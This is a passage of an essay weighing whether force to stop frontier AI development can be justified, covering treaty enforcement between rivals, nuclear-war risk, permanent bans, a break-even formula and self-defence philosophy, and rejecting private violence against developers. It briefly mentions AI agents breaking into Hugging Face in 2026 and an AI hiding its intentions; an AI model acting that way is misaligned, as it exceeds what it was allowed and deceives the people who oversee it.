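Carlsmith traces the danger to enforcement between rival countries. A national regulator can stop a project without controlling any AI, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them, but rival countries have no neutral party to do this. If the United States wanted an international body to approve its next model, the inspectors would need to see how the model works, and the US government would assume that any Chinese inspectors would pass the algorithms to Beijing. The rivals could avoid this problem by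 sharing all their secrets or merging their projects. Alternatively, one country could become strong enough to impose its own rules, the outcome that worries Carlsmith most, even if that country is a democracy.

A halt that allows no new systems to be approved concentrates less power than one that does, because nobody has to decide whose project may go ahead. But it leaves no agreed way to resume development.

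The best reply is that AI may concentrate power even more if nobody restrains it. A company or government that reached superintelligence first might not need anyone else's cooperation. Kokotajlo says the current plans of Anthropic and OpenAI would concentrate power at least as badly as the schemes safety advocates once proposed. His aims include spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

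A LessWrong commenter doubted that enforcers would follow such a plan. The commenter argued that every plan to share power has a nearly identical version in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would rationally choose that version. Kokotajlo answered that this is a matter of degree, and that several governments, some of them democracies, are much less dangerous together than a single dictator. He is right about that, but the commenter's point is a good reason not to rely on the enforcers' good intentions.

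A better safeguard is to make abuse difficult. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which a monitoring system works only if several independent parties consent, and each official sees only the information needed for their task. Requiring consent also makes it harder to harass a rival with inspections. However, it slows enforcement and, as in the draft treaty, lets a government protect its own secret project.

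### War between nuclear powers

Threats are what most clearly separate coercive prevention from a voluntary agreement, and they lead to the gravest of the objections:

1. Some states will not stop unless others threaten them.
2. The states most able to build AGI have nuclear weapons.
3. Threats between nuclear powers can end in war, because one side misjudges the other or neither will back down.
4. Enforcing a ban on such states therefore adds to the risk of nuclear war.

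In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles. The Soviet Union did so after both sides made concessions, which is an encouraging precedent, but the crisis might have led to nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the chance of that at between a third and a half, according to Bostrom. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, however, thought the risk of nuclear war had always been very low.

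If enforcing an AI ban had a one-in-five chance of causing a crisis that serious, and such a crisis had a one-in-ten chance of ending in nuclear war, the ban would add two percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. With Kennedy's odds, it would add about seven to ten.

Under Plan A, the United States and China could each destroy the other's compute, but would lose their own by doing so. This has the same weakness as other deterrence by sabotage, because neither country would have anything like missile-detection radar to show when to act. The LessWrong critic who makes the radar comparison adds that governments might also use the threat for other purposes. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' compute.

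A race to build AGI can also start a war, so not all of this risk should count against the ban. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that if America's adversaries see its AI development as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action. This could happen even if the adversaries were wrong about what the technology can do. If a race and an enforced ban each raised the risk of nuclear war by two percentage points, choosing the ban over the race would not increase that risk.

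Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make itself safer by demonstrating restraint in how it would use powerful AI. Their reasoning also applies to a coalition enforcing a ban, because a government that accepts the same limits it demands of its rival gives the rival less to fear than one that uses the ban to protect its own lead. Threats will still be dangerous, and Carlsmith expects the risk of conflict to grow as enforcement relies more on them. He adds that a great-power war could itself endanger humanity's whole future, particularly once AI has produced more destructive weapons.

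### An advantage for authoritarian states

A ban could help an authoritarian state dominate the world if democracies lead in AI, the ban slows them more than it slows authoritarian states, and advanced AI can give a country lasting dominance.

Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that restricting AI development could help authoritarian rivals gain ground. Democracies might regulate their own companies while their rivals do not. Even under an international agreement, the trailing country would have time to catch up, and safety reviews might reveal the leader's algorithms to it. An authoritarian government could probably also cheat more easily, since it has less to fear from journalists and whistleblowers.

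A ban wouldn't necessarily have this effect. Carlsmith notes that in principle it could freeze every country in its current position, and chip controls would most restrict countries that can't make advanced chips. The objection is strongest against a ban that binds only companies in democracies. Such a ban uses too little force to restrain foreign rivals, but putting more pressure on them increases the danger of war. So a coalition that changes only the amount of force will have trouble satisfying both sets of critics. It would do better to offer rivals terms that they have their own reasons to keep.

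Those terms may be hard to find. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman observes that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as "technologically enforced containment". He is right that a shared danger doesn't settle which country should be ahead. But the more both governments fear losing control of AI, the more of their relative position they should be willing to give up for safety.

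The size of the authoritarian advantage also depends on whether anyone can control superintelligence. If nobody can, it makes no difference which country builds it. Suppose a ban raised an authoritarian state's chance of winning by ten percentage points, and whatever the winner built had a 20% chance of destroying everyone. The ban could then add at most eight points to the risk of lasting authoritarian rule. The true figure would be lower, because the first country to build superintelligence might not be able to dominate the others permanently. A race also doesn't guarantee that a democracy will win or remain one afterwards.

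### Secret projects and weaker safety research

Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay that a ban would make AI less safe even if nobody abused the power to enforce it. Researchers learn how to control AI by testing ideas on capable systems. A ban would freeze the systems they can legally use, while illegal labs and countries outside the ban would continue with less caution. The gap between what AI can do and what people can control would therefore grow.

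She expected the least careful researchers to move to countries without a ban or work for them remotely. She also expected companies operating legally to exploit loopholes, and safety researchers to lose time waiting for governments to approve their experiments.

Later events have supported some of this. Belrose thought researchers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, and that testing ideas only on models of that strength would teach them too little. If governments had stopped development in 2023, researchers could not have studied anything like the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. But that attack also counts against her optimism about how well alignment was going. Her argument is also weaker against a stop starting now, because researchers have much more to study in today's models.

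Her prediction about secret labs is untested, since no government has banned frontier training. Smugglers have evaded the existing chip controls, so some people would presumably evade a ban, but they would have to work with fewer chips and couldn't recruit openly. Carlsmith expects a government serious about a ban to deter most illegal research within its borders, as governments already do with chemical weapons, although AI would offer much larger rewards.

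How much work goes underground also depends on what the ban covers. Belrose assumed that a realistic pause would not cover hardware, but the draft treaty would restrict it. A military exemption would make the problem much worse. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom warns that such an exemption could shift AI work from civilian companies to armed forces, where there is less outside scrutiny, more interest in destructive uses and perhaps less competent safety research. It could also make an AI-assisted coup more likely.

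A commenter on another LessWrong post, *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, points out that governments could lift the ban and let developers proceed slowly if safety research turns out to need stronger models. That would answer much of Belrose's objection, provided that governments were willing to lift the ban.

### Temporary bans that do not end

Matthew Barnett doubts that they would be willing, for these reasons:

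1. Governments will want proof of safety before they lift a ban.
2. An AI might hide its intentions, so researchers may be unable to provide proof for decades.
3. The longer the ban lasts, the more officials will fear a sudden jump when it ends.
4. People who dislike AI for other reasons, such as the loss of jobs, will campaign to keep the ban.
5. A ban that governments intend as temporary may therefore continue indefinitely.

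In 2023, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI by law for more than ten years with no fixed end. His main example is Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The moratorium became part of a complete phase-out, and the last German reactors closed in 2023. He adds that the effects of harsh enforcement could outlast the ban, much as decades of communist rule still influence how eastern Germans vote.

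The rest of the historical record is mixed. Biologists resumed most recombinant DNA work within a year of their 1974 moratorium, and the US government's 2014 pause in funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous ended after three years. Bans on human cloning have lasted. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, though Matthew Barnett counts it among those that became permanent because a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground. An AI ban could also collapse after one country broke it, since that country might become very rich.

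His two main warnings also limit each other. If falling compute needs will defeat any ban short of a police state, only a police state can make a ban last indefinitely. A ban enforced only by data-centre inspections is more likely to fail than to last forever.

Bostrom argues that some kinds of pause could become permanent more easily than others. If a leading company pauses, its pause ends by itself once competitors catch up. A government moratorium can last much longer, especially if it comes from a mass movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful rather than from officials solving a technical problem. A tightly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because nobody outside it could continue the work.

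Governments can reduce that risk with an expiry clause, so that the ban ends unless legislators vote to renew it. Carlsmith suggests such clauses, along with transparency requirements and independent oversight bodies, to prevent entrenchment. Expiry clauses don't always work as intended. The US Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then kept renewing them until some lapsed in 2020. Rival developers would also know from an expiry date when to have their chips and plans ready. Frequent reviews, each allowing only a limited step forward, would give them less to prepare for.

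The commenter on slowdowns also points out that if nobody can tell when it is safe to end a pause, nobody can tell whether it is safe to keep building AI either. Because safety is hard to prove, a ban would probably last a long time, but that difficulty alone is not a reason to oppose one.

### Is a badly enforced ban worse than none?

Some critics would accept a strong worldwide ban but fear that governments will adopt a weak one. Only careful developers would obey it, leaving careless ones to build the most powerful systems. If the ban came too early or achieved nothing visible, the public might also refuse to support a better one later.

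Karnofsky (2023) took these dangers seriously but reached a more favourable conclusion. In *We're Not Ready*, he said that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause AI development, including work on better algorithms and the production of more chips for large training runs. He then considered two much weaker measures.

In one scenario, Congress, with broad public support, bans training runs larger than those behind the best existing models until scientists can convincingly put a limit on the risk. No other country has to join, domestic enforcement starts out fairly weak, and companies may keep making better chips and algorithms. Karnofsky called this "probably a good thing", because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. In the other scenario, a president imposes the pause by executive orders that the next administration will probably cancel,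 and enforcement is patchy. Karnofsky thought this would be bad, but he had little confidence in either judgment.

Both measures are weakly enforced, so what separates them is mainly whether they would last and lead to something stronger. Suppose that a weak ban raises the risk of catastrophe by one point if it stays weak, and lowers it by five if it grows into an enforced international agreement. If *p* is the chance that it grows, the weak ban helps when

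5*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means when *p* is above one in six, or about 17%. Someone who expects other countries to follow America's example should support the weak ban. Someone who expects them to take advantage of it should not.

Karnofsky's family tie to Anthropic gave him a financial interest in opposing a moratorium, so his cautious support for one deserves some extra weight. Like the measure he favoured, the Sanders bill would need Congress to pass it, but its limit on training is well below today's frontier, so it would stop more work than he had in mind.

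Waiting for a perfect ban could make even a strong one harder to achieve. Peter Barnett warns that the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could eventually leave governments unable to restrain AI at all. A weak ban that kept track of chips might preserve the option of a stronger one. A ban only on the public release of new models, with no tracking of chips, would add little to what governments could do later.

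### A break-even test

Since both AI and enforcement could be catastrophic, a fair test has to compare the risk that force removes with the risk that it adds. Let *s* be the chance that force works, *R* the risk of an AI catastrophe without it and *r* the risk if it works. If *w* is the added risk of a catastrophic war, *t* the added risk of lasting tyranny and *k* the weight given to tyranny compared with an AI catastrophe, force passes when

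*s*(*R* − *r*) > *w* + *kt*.

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that force has a 50% chance of working and, if it works, would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The expected reduction is 0.5 × 10 = 5 percentage points. Suppose also that force adds two points to the risk of war and four to the risk of tyranny, and that war counts as much as an AI catastrophe and tyranny half as much. The added risks are then equivalent to 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 points, so force has a net benefit of one point.

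If the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at only 5%, and force would cut it to 2.5%, the gain is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 points. The cost is still four points, which clearly exceeds the gain.

The result in the first case is fragile, as changing one assumption at a time shows:

| Assumption | Gain (points) | Cost (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 4 | Passes by 1 |
| AI risk is 5%, cut to 2.5% | 1.25 | 4 | Fails by 2.75 |
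| AI risk is 80%, cut to 40% | 20 | 4 | Passes by 16 |
| Force has only a 30% chance of working | 3 | 4 | Fails by 1 |
| A failed attempt raises AI risk to 24% | 3 | 4 | Fails by 1 |
| Force adds 7 points of war risk | 5 | 9 | Fails by 4 |
| Tyranny is as bad as an AI catastrophe | 5 | 6 | Fails by 1 |
| Without force, a race would carry 1 point of war risk and 2 of tyranny | 5 | 2 | Passes by 3 |

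If everything else stays as in the original example, force must have more than a 40% chance of working to be worthwhile. If it halves the risk of an AI catastrophe, that risk must be above 16% to begin with. Force must also add less than three percentage points to the risk of war and less than six to the risk of tyranny.

The starting risk usually decides whether force is justified, because people disagree about it more than about anything else in the formula. Even one person's estimate can be wide enough to allow both answers. Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, at between 10% and 90% if companies built it soon. Under the formula, if force halved a 10% risk, the gain would be 2.5 points, too little to justify force. Halving a 90% risk would gain 22.5 points, easily enough to justify it.

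Matthew Barnett agrees that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he opposes building one because he doesn't think the evidence shows that a catastrophe is coming. thedavidsj thinks draconian measures would probably create more risk than they prevented, and that a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction. Better evidence about AI could change Barnett's mind, but thedavidsj might also need to see a way of controlling chips that nobody could use for oppression.

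The chance of success matters almost as much, and it depends heavily on the target. A government will usually succeed in closing an illegal lab at home but may fail when it threatens another nuclear power. The test also leaves out the harm from delay, because a voluntary stop of equal length would cause it too. That harm does count when comparing force with no stop at all. If other threats to civilisation pose a 0.1% risk a year, a ten-year stop with a 50% chance of working would add about half a percentage point, and force would then pass the test in the original example by only half a point.

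A plan can pass the test even if one part of it does more harm than good. Suppose that penalties, inspections and chip controls alone have a 40% chance of working, and add half a point to the risk of war and three points to the risk of tyranny. These measures gain four points and lose two, so they pass by two. Adding the threat of military strikes raises the chance of success to 50%, but it also raises the added risks to the original two points for war and four for tyranny. The threat gains one point and loses two, so the whole plan passes by only one.

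## Whether force against AI developers can be justified

A plan can pass the break-even test and still be wrong. A surgeon who killed one patient for his organs to save five others would save more lives than he took, but almost everyone would condemn the killing because the patient had a right to his life. Similarly, a person can think that stopping AGI development would do more good than harm and still deny that anyone may force unwilling developers to stop. Supporters of force have to explain why a developer has no right to carry on.

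### Stopping a developer as defence of others

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, starts from the principle that you may risk your own life on a bet that could make you rich, but if you risk your neighbour's life too, she has a complaint, even if she would share the winnings. The post compares building AGI to drugging a short-sighted stranger in an alley and correcting her eyesight while she is unconscious. Even if the surgery succeeds, it wrongs her by taking away her choice. A company that builds AGI likewise bets the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it.

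The argument for force then runs:

1. Building AGI exposes everyone to a serious risk of death.
2. Most of these people have not consented.
3. Exposing people to such a risk without their consent violates their rights.
4. People may use force to prevent serious violations of their own or others' rights.
5. So people may use force to stop someone from building AGI.

The post argues for the first three steps. It predicts forceful resistance more than it defends such resistance, so the fourth step needs an argument from another source.

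Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, never for his own good. Mill thought a "definite risk of damage" to others was enough for an act to lose the protection of liberty. He added that harm to others doesn't always justify interference, because interfering may make things worse.

The post also argues that even a safe AGI would be an act of aggression, because it would impose its maker's values on everyone else. It imagines the maker about to launch it while the world's 8 billion people, one at a time, learn what will happen and may shoot the maker to prevent it. The post's author guesses that the maker would be dead before the hundredth person. That guess may be right, but whether someone would shoot is a poor test of right and wrong, since somebody would probably have shot the inventor of the contraceptive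 pill too. A commenter pointed out that the same reasoning would condemn industrialisation. Mill did not count losing out in fair competition, or disliking how others live, as a relevant harm. The case for force is therefore much stronger when it rests on the risk of death or conquest.

### Objections to treating risk as aggression

Experts disagree about how dangerous AGI would be. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct? (2026)* puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it, but denies that this entails a ban. That leaves open what should happen to a developer who can't show that the risks are manageable and continues anyway. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk (2025)* argues from the human right to life that states have an international obligation to regulate AI.

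Disagreement about whether AI development is dangerous doesn't by itself rule out using force to stop it. If it did, a factory owner could keep a leaking chemical tank by hiring an expert to deny the leak. Fear isn't enough to justify force either, because then anyone could justify attacking a neighbour by claiming to be afraid. Somebody impartial has to judge the evidence. A country's courts can do this for its own companies, but rival states have no court that both trust.

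Most developers intend to benefit people. Their intentions affect how much blame or punishment they deserve, but have much less bearing on whether others are justified in stopping them.

A more difficult objection is that nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death. Drivers, for example, accept some danger from one another in return for being allowed to drive. Most people have no comparable trade with a frontier developer, because they have no AGI project of their own. The developer could reply that these people would get cures and wealth instead. But the developer alone sets the terms of that exchange, and a serious risk of extinction is not a normal risk.

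Finally, a ban stops people before they have harmed anyone. Robert Nozick discussed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a country spinning a roulette wheel with a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of war on its neighbour. He argued that the neighbour may act in self-defence, but may not attack a country just for growing stronger, even if the chance of a later attack is the same. The stronger country would still have to make a further, wrong decision to cause the harm, while the country spinning the wheel has already done everything necessary.

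A training run that might produce an uncontrollable system resembles the roulette wheel, because disaster could follow without anyone making another decision. Buying chips is more like growing stronger, since the buyer may use them for something harmless, such as weather forecasting. By Nozick's reasoning, force is easier to justify against a dangerous training run than against a stockpile of chips, although the stockpile may be easier to find. He held to this distinction even when waiting would weaken the defender.

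Mill opposed banning the sale of poisons, which have both good and bad uses, but would have let governments require sellers to record who bought them. A register of chips is a similar measure, and much easier to defend than destroying the chips.

### The tests for defensive force

"Self-Defense" (*Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, 2021) distinguishes two main justifications for harming someone. One is that the person is liable to the harm, meaning he has no right against it in the circumstances. A would-be murderer is liable to the force his victim needs to stop him. The other is that the harm is the lesser evil, as when a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. That person keeps his right not to be killed, so the harm must prevent something much worse, and many philosophers think he or his family should receive compensation.

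**Probability.** *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. The paper argues that AI needs a much stricter standard than NASA's because billions of lives are at stake instead of seven. Even a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction would mean 82,000 expected deaths among 8.2 billion people, who, unlike astronauts, did not volunteer. Amodei and Musk have estimated the risk at 10% or more, which is at least 10,000 times NASA's target.

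A risk can be too high to impose on others without justifying every kind of force. Nozick considered drawing the line at a fixed amount of expected harm, but he could find no principled place to put it. The case for force also depends on how much it would reduce the risk. If five companies were racing and the total risk was 10%, stopping one of them might reduce it only to 9.5%.

**Necessity.** Force is unnecessary if a gentler method would work. If refusing a licence will stop a company, officials don't need to raid it. The comparison must account for each method's chance of success. In the encyclopedia's example, a victim can kill his attacker, with a 90% chance of saving himself, or break the attacker's arm, with a 10% chance. Killing seems necessary then, but perhaps not if breaking the arm had a 70% chance. By the same reasoning, an airstrike on an AI project could be unnecessary if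 chip controls would probably stop the project and the airstrike was only somewhat more likely to succeed.

A defender can also be responsible for having no gentler option. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a victim destroys his own Taser and then has to shoot his attacker. A government would be in a similar position if it neglected inspections and chip controls for ten years and then said it had no choice but to bomb. The philosopher Jonas Haeg thinks such past choices count against a defender only when the attacker is not to blame, and some sincere developers may not be. Even then, he thinks those choices make force harder to justify but do not forbid it.

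To be proportionate, force must not do excessive harm compared with the harm it prevents. A defender may do more harm to people who are liable than to bystanders, such as a data centre's cleaners or hospital patients who depend on its computers.

Suppose that bombing a data centre would kill 50 people and reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The strike would save 8.2 million lives in expectation, so it looks proportionate even if all 50 people killed are bystanders. If it also had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 2 billion people, it would cause 20 million expected deaths and be disproportionate.

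The proportionality test offers little protection against unjustified violence unless the evidence is strong and the defender has also met the test of necessity. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, reducing the risk by one in a million is equivalent to saving 8,200 people. Anyone who persuaded himself that violence would reduce the risk even slightly could therefore call almost any violent act proportionate.

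Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable to defensive harm. On the culpability account, only people who are to blame for an unjust threat are liable. On the responsibility account, which Jeff McMahan defends in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), a person can be liable without being to blame. In his best-known example, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car and is about to hit a pedestrian. He thinks it fairer that the driver bear the harm rather than the pedestrian, because she chose to drive knowing that it carried some risk.

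Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, uses the term "minimally responsible threatener" for someone like this, including a person with good but mistaken reasons to think a risky activity safe. If a system really is dangerous, the two accounts give roughly these results:

| Person | Culpability account | Responsibility account |
|---|---|---|
| Executive who believes the risk is 10% and continues for profit | Liable | Liable |
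| Executive who tests carefully and has good reason to think the system safe | Not liable | Liable, perhaps to less harm |
| Engineer who knowingly helps with a reckless training run | Probably liable | Liable |
| Cleaner who knows nothing about the training run | Not liable | Not liable |

An executive can also be to blame without believing in the danger. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems (2024)* compares negligence to never having one's brakes checked, and says developers have a duty to test their systems extensively before releasing them. Developers who know a system's record can be reckless if they accept too much risk, though the paper gives no general rule for how much is too much.

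The engineer can't escape liability just by saying that someone else would have done the work. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a murderer holds his victim in a bath while 110 people each pour in a litre of water, and 100 litres are enough to drown the victim. No single helper makes a difference, yet it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of them if that is the only way to escape.

Philosophical disputes about when responsibility for a threat justifies force are mostly about killing. Cancelling a training run costs its developer money, so even slight responsibility may be enough to justify it. A company that objects to a licensing law therefore can't rely on philosophers' doubts about killing a careful driver whose car has gone out of control.

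The people who use force can be wrong too. McMahan describes a homeowner who sees a man at her door and reasonably mistakes him for his twin brother, an escaped murderer. If she aims her gun at him, she becomes the unjust threat, and on the responsibility account he may defend himself. A coalition that bombed a data centre would risk the same mistake. If the AI would have been safe, the coalition would have killed people who threatened nobody.

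### Nozick on compensation

Nozick is a demanding judge of any ban, because he thought that the only legitimate state was one that protects life, liberty, property and contracts, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains. Even so, he allowed some bans on risky activities. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he sets out three ways to treat an act that might violate someone's rights:

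- forbid it and punish anyone who does it;
- permit it if the person doing it compensates whoever is actually harmed;
- permit it if the person doing it compensates everyone put at risk.

An AI company could not compensate people after human extinction, because nobody would be left. Compensating everyone in advance would be too expensive. If a project carried a 1% risk of killing everyone, and people valued their lives at $1 million each, the company would owe each person $10,000. That comes to $82 trillion, roughly two thirds of what the world produces in a year. Unless the company can reduce the risk enormously, the remaining option is to ban the project.

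Those who impose a ban may owe compensation too. Nozick's Principle of Compensation requires those who gain security from a ban to make up for the disadvantage it causes to people whose actions only might have harmed others. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If others forbid him to drive for their own safety, they seriously disadvantage him in a society that depends on cars, and should cover the cost of taxis or a chauffeur.

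Nozick didn't think everyone who loses by a ban is owed compensation. People who stop a man from playing Russian roulette on them don't have to compensate him, and a factory's neighbours owe its owner nothing for forbidding a cheap but dangerous manufacturing process. Nozick measured disadvantage against the normal situation, so losing one's most profitable option doesn't count as a disadvantage if other reasonable options remain.

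On this principle, Google and Anthropic would have no claim to the profits they had hoped to make from AGI, since they could still sell their existing models. A small company that could do only frontier research might have a better claim. So might researchers who couldn't find other work, though most probably could. Lack of money is a poor excuse for treating researchers badly, since paying $1 million a year to each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would cost $5 billion a year, or about 61 cents for every person in the world.

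Nozick also thought a person should not profit from agreeing not to endanger others. He compared this with a protection racket, whose victims pay for safety they would have had without the racketeers. On this view, a state that started an AGI project only to be paid for stopping it would deserve no compensation.

Countries are harder to judge. The United States and China might have gained the most wealth and power from AGI, but under an equal ban they would mainly lose their most profitable option. A poor country with many sick people might have gained the most in lives saved. Nozick's principle would give it little compensation, because it would be no worse off than before and the ban may not have forbidden anything it planned to do.

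That seems too harsh. The country's patients did not endanger anyone, and if the ban delays their cure, they suffer for everyone else's safety. The lesser-evil justification supports compensating them, or at least giving them priority in whatever medical AI the ban still allows. If a coalition also withholds chips that the country needs for ordinary work, Nozick would count that as a disadvantage. The AI infrastructure that the draft treaty offers its members would then be partly owed to them, not just an inducement.

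Governments did something similar in 1990, when they created the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The fund covers the added costs of switching but not all the profit manufacturers might have made, which is close to what Nozick's principle requires.

### Lawful force and private violence

On 13 April 2026, soon after an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* to explain why building AGI could be an attack on everyone without giving everyone the right to fight back.

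Yudkowsky distinguishes predictable force under law from violence by individuals. A government can announce what it forbids and what it will do to violators, so a developer can avoid the force by complying. Individual attackers set no such rules, so Altman could not have protected his house from a man with a firebomb by complying.

The essay also argues that private violence would not stop AI. If attackers ruined one company, its researchers would move to others, so only a law that covered every developer could work. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that an act must be effective because it is terrible. He writes that a parent could kill a hundred puppies and still not save a child from cancer.

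He adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with working police. A commenter supported this with a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues. In the experiments it covered, people read about protests, and nonviolent protest increased their support for the cause by 0.25 standard deviations, while violence had no clear effect. Another commenter replied that successful violent groups often hide or excuse what they did, and that researchers may hesitate to publish evidence that violence works. The experiments also measured opinions, not whether the protesters won.

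The evidence about AI in particular is more convincing. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* points out that states and large companies have far more force than their critics, and that AI is developed in many places. An attack on one office would leave the others working and give governments a reason to suppress the critics.

Some readers still asked whether terrorism would be right if it worked. The tests for defensive force give a reason to say no that depends less on statistics. A lone attacker can't offer a developer a licence or an inspection first, so he can hardly show that violence is necessary. He also acts on his own judgment of a disputed danger, with nobody to correct him if he is wrong. *You Can't Trust Violence* describes its author's warning to AI companies' security teams when a former leader of the protest group Stop AI disappeared after hinting at violence.

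Yudkowsky's distinction is weaker where governments are lawless. One commenter argued that Parliament's war against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was violating, not because it was part of the state. Another, who lives in Russia, described laws that make everyone a criminal so that officials can punish whomever they like. Both examples suggest that force deserves respect only when those who use it follow known and fair rules, which a government may not do. Neither example justifies the firebomber, who follows no public rules either.

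### States that never agreed to the law

Yudkowsky would use lawful force even against countries that reject the law, as he argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, his *Time* article on airstrikes. He had also once speculated about a treaty that provided for using nuclear weapons. Readers commenting on the 2026 essay quote his later apology for that remark, in which he says conventional weapons would be enough.

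The part of his argument about predictability does apply to such countries. A coalition can publish its limits, warn a holdout and promise to leave it alone if it complies. But a protection racket can be predictable too, so predictability doesn't give anyone authority.

Consent would give the coalition authority over its members. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, sets out the principle that informed consent justifies an institution's actions towards those who consent. A state that signs a treaty has accepted its penalties, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent.

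Warren also describes a dilemma that the anarchist Roy Childs put to the novelist Ayn Rand in 1969. If a government shuts down a peaceful competitor, it initiates force, which Rand condemned. If it allows the competitor, it gives up the monopoly on force that makes it a state. A coalition seeking a worldwide AI ban faces much the same choice. If it attacks a holdout, it seems to be the aggressor, and if it leaves the holdout alone, the ban isn't worldwide.

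The coalition can escape the dilemma only by showing that the holdout is already endangering others, since defending people from an attacker doesn't require the attacker's consent. The coalition would then be acting in defence rather than enforcing a law, so it would have to pass all the tests for defensive force. It could stop a dangerous training run, but it could not punish the holdout merely for exceeding a treaty limit that the holdout never accepted. The draft treaty's limit on training is far below the level at which anyone has shown a model to be dangerous, so exceeding it would be weak evidence of a threat.

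Britain once used force against another country's ships to protect the people they were carrying into slavery. In 1845, after Brazil let an agreement on searching ships lapse, Parliament authorised the Royal Navy to seize Brazilian slave ships. Brazil protested that this violated its sovereignty. The navy entered Brazilian ports in 1850, and Brazil passed an effective ban on the trade that year. Few people today would object that the slave traders had not consented. But unlike the people on those ships, who were already captive, the victims of an AI project would be hypothetical until it was too late to save them.

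A coalition is also like a vigilante in that no court has authority over both it and its target. It can reduce the danger of judging its own case by including rival powers, showing its evidence to neutral countries and giving the holdout a hearing. It should also offer the holdout membership on equal terms and compensation for real disadvantages. The holdout still would not have consented, but it would have some of the protections that citizens have under laws they personally opposed. The coalition's members could not honestly claim to be defending anyone from the kind of training they wanted to bomb if they kept running it themselves.
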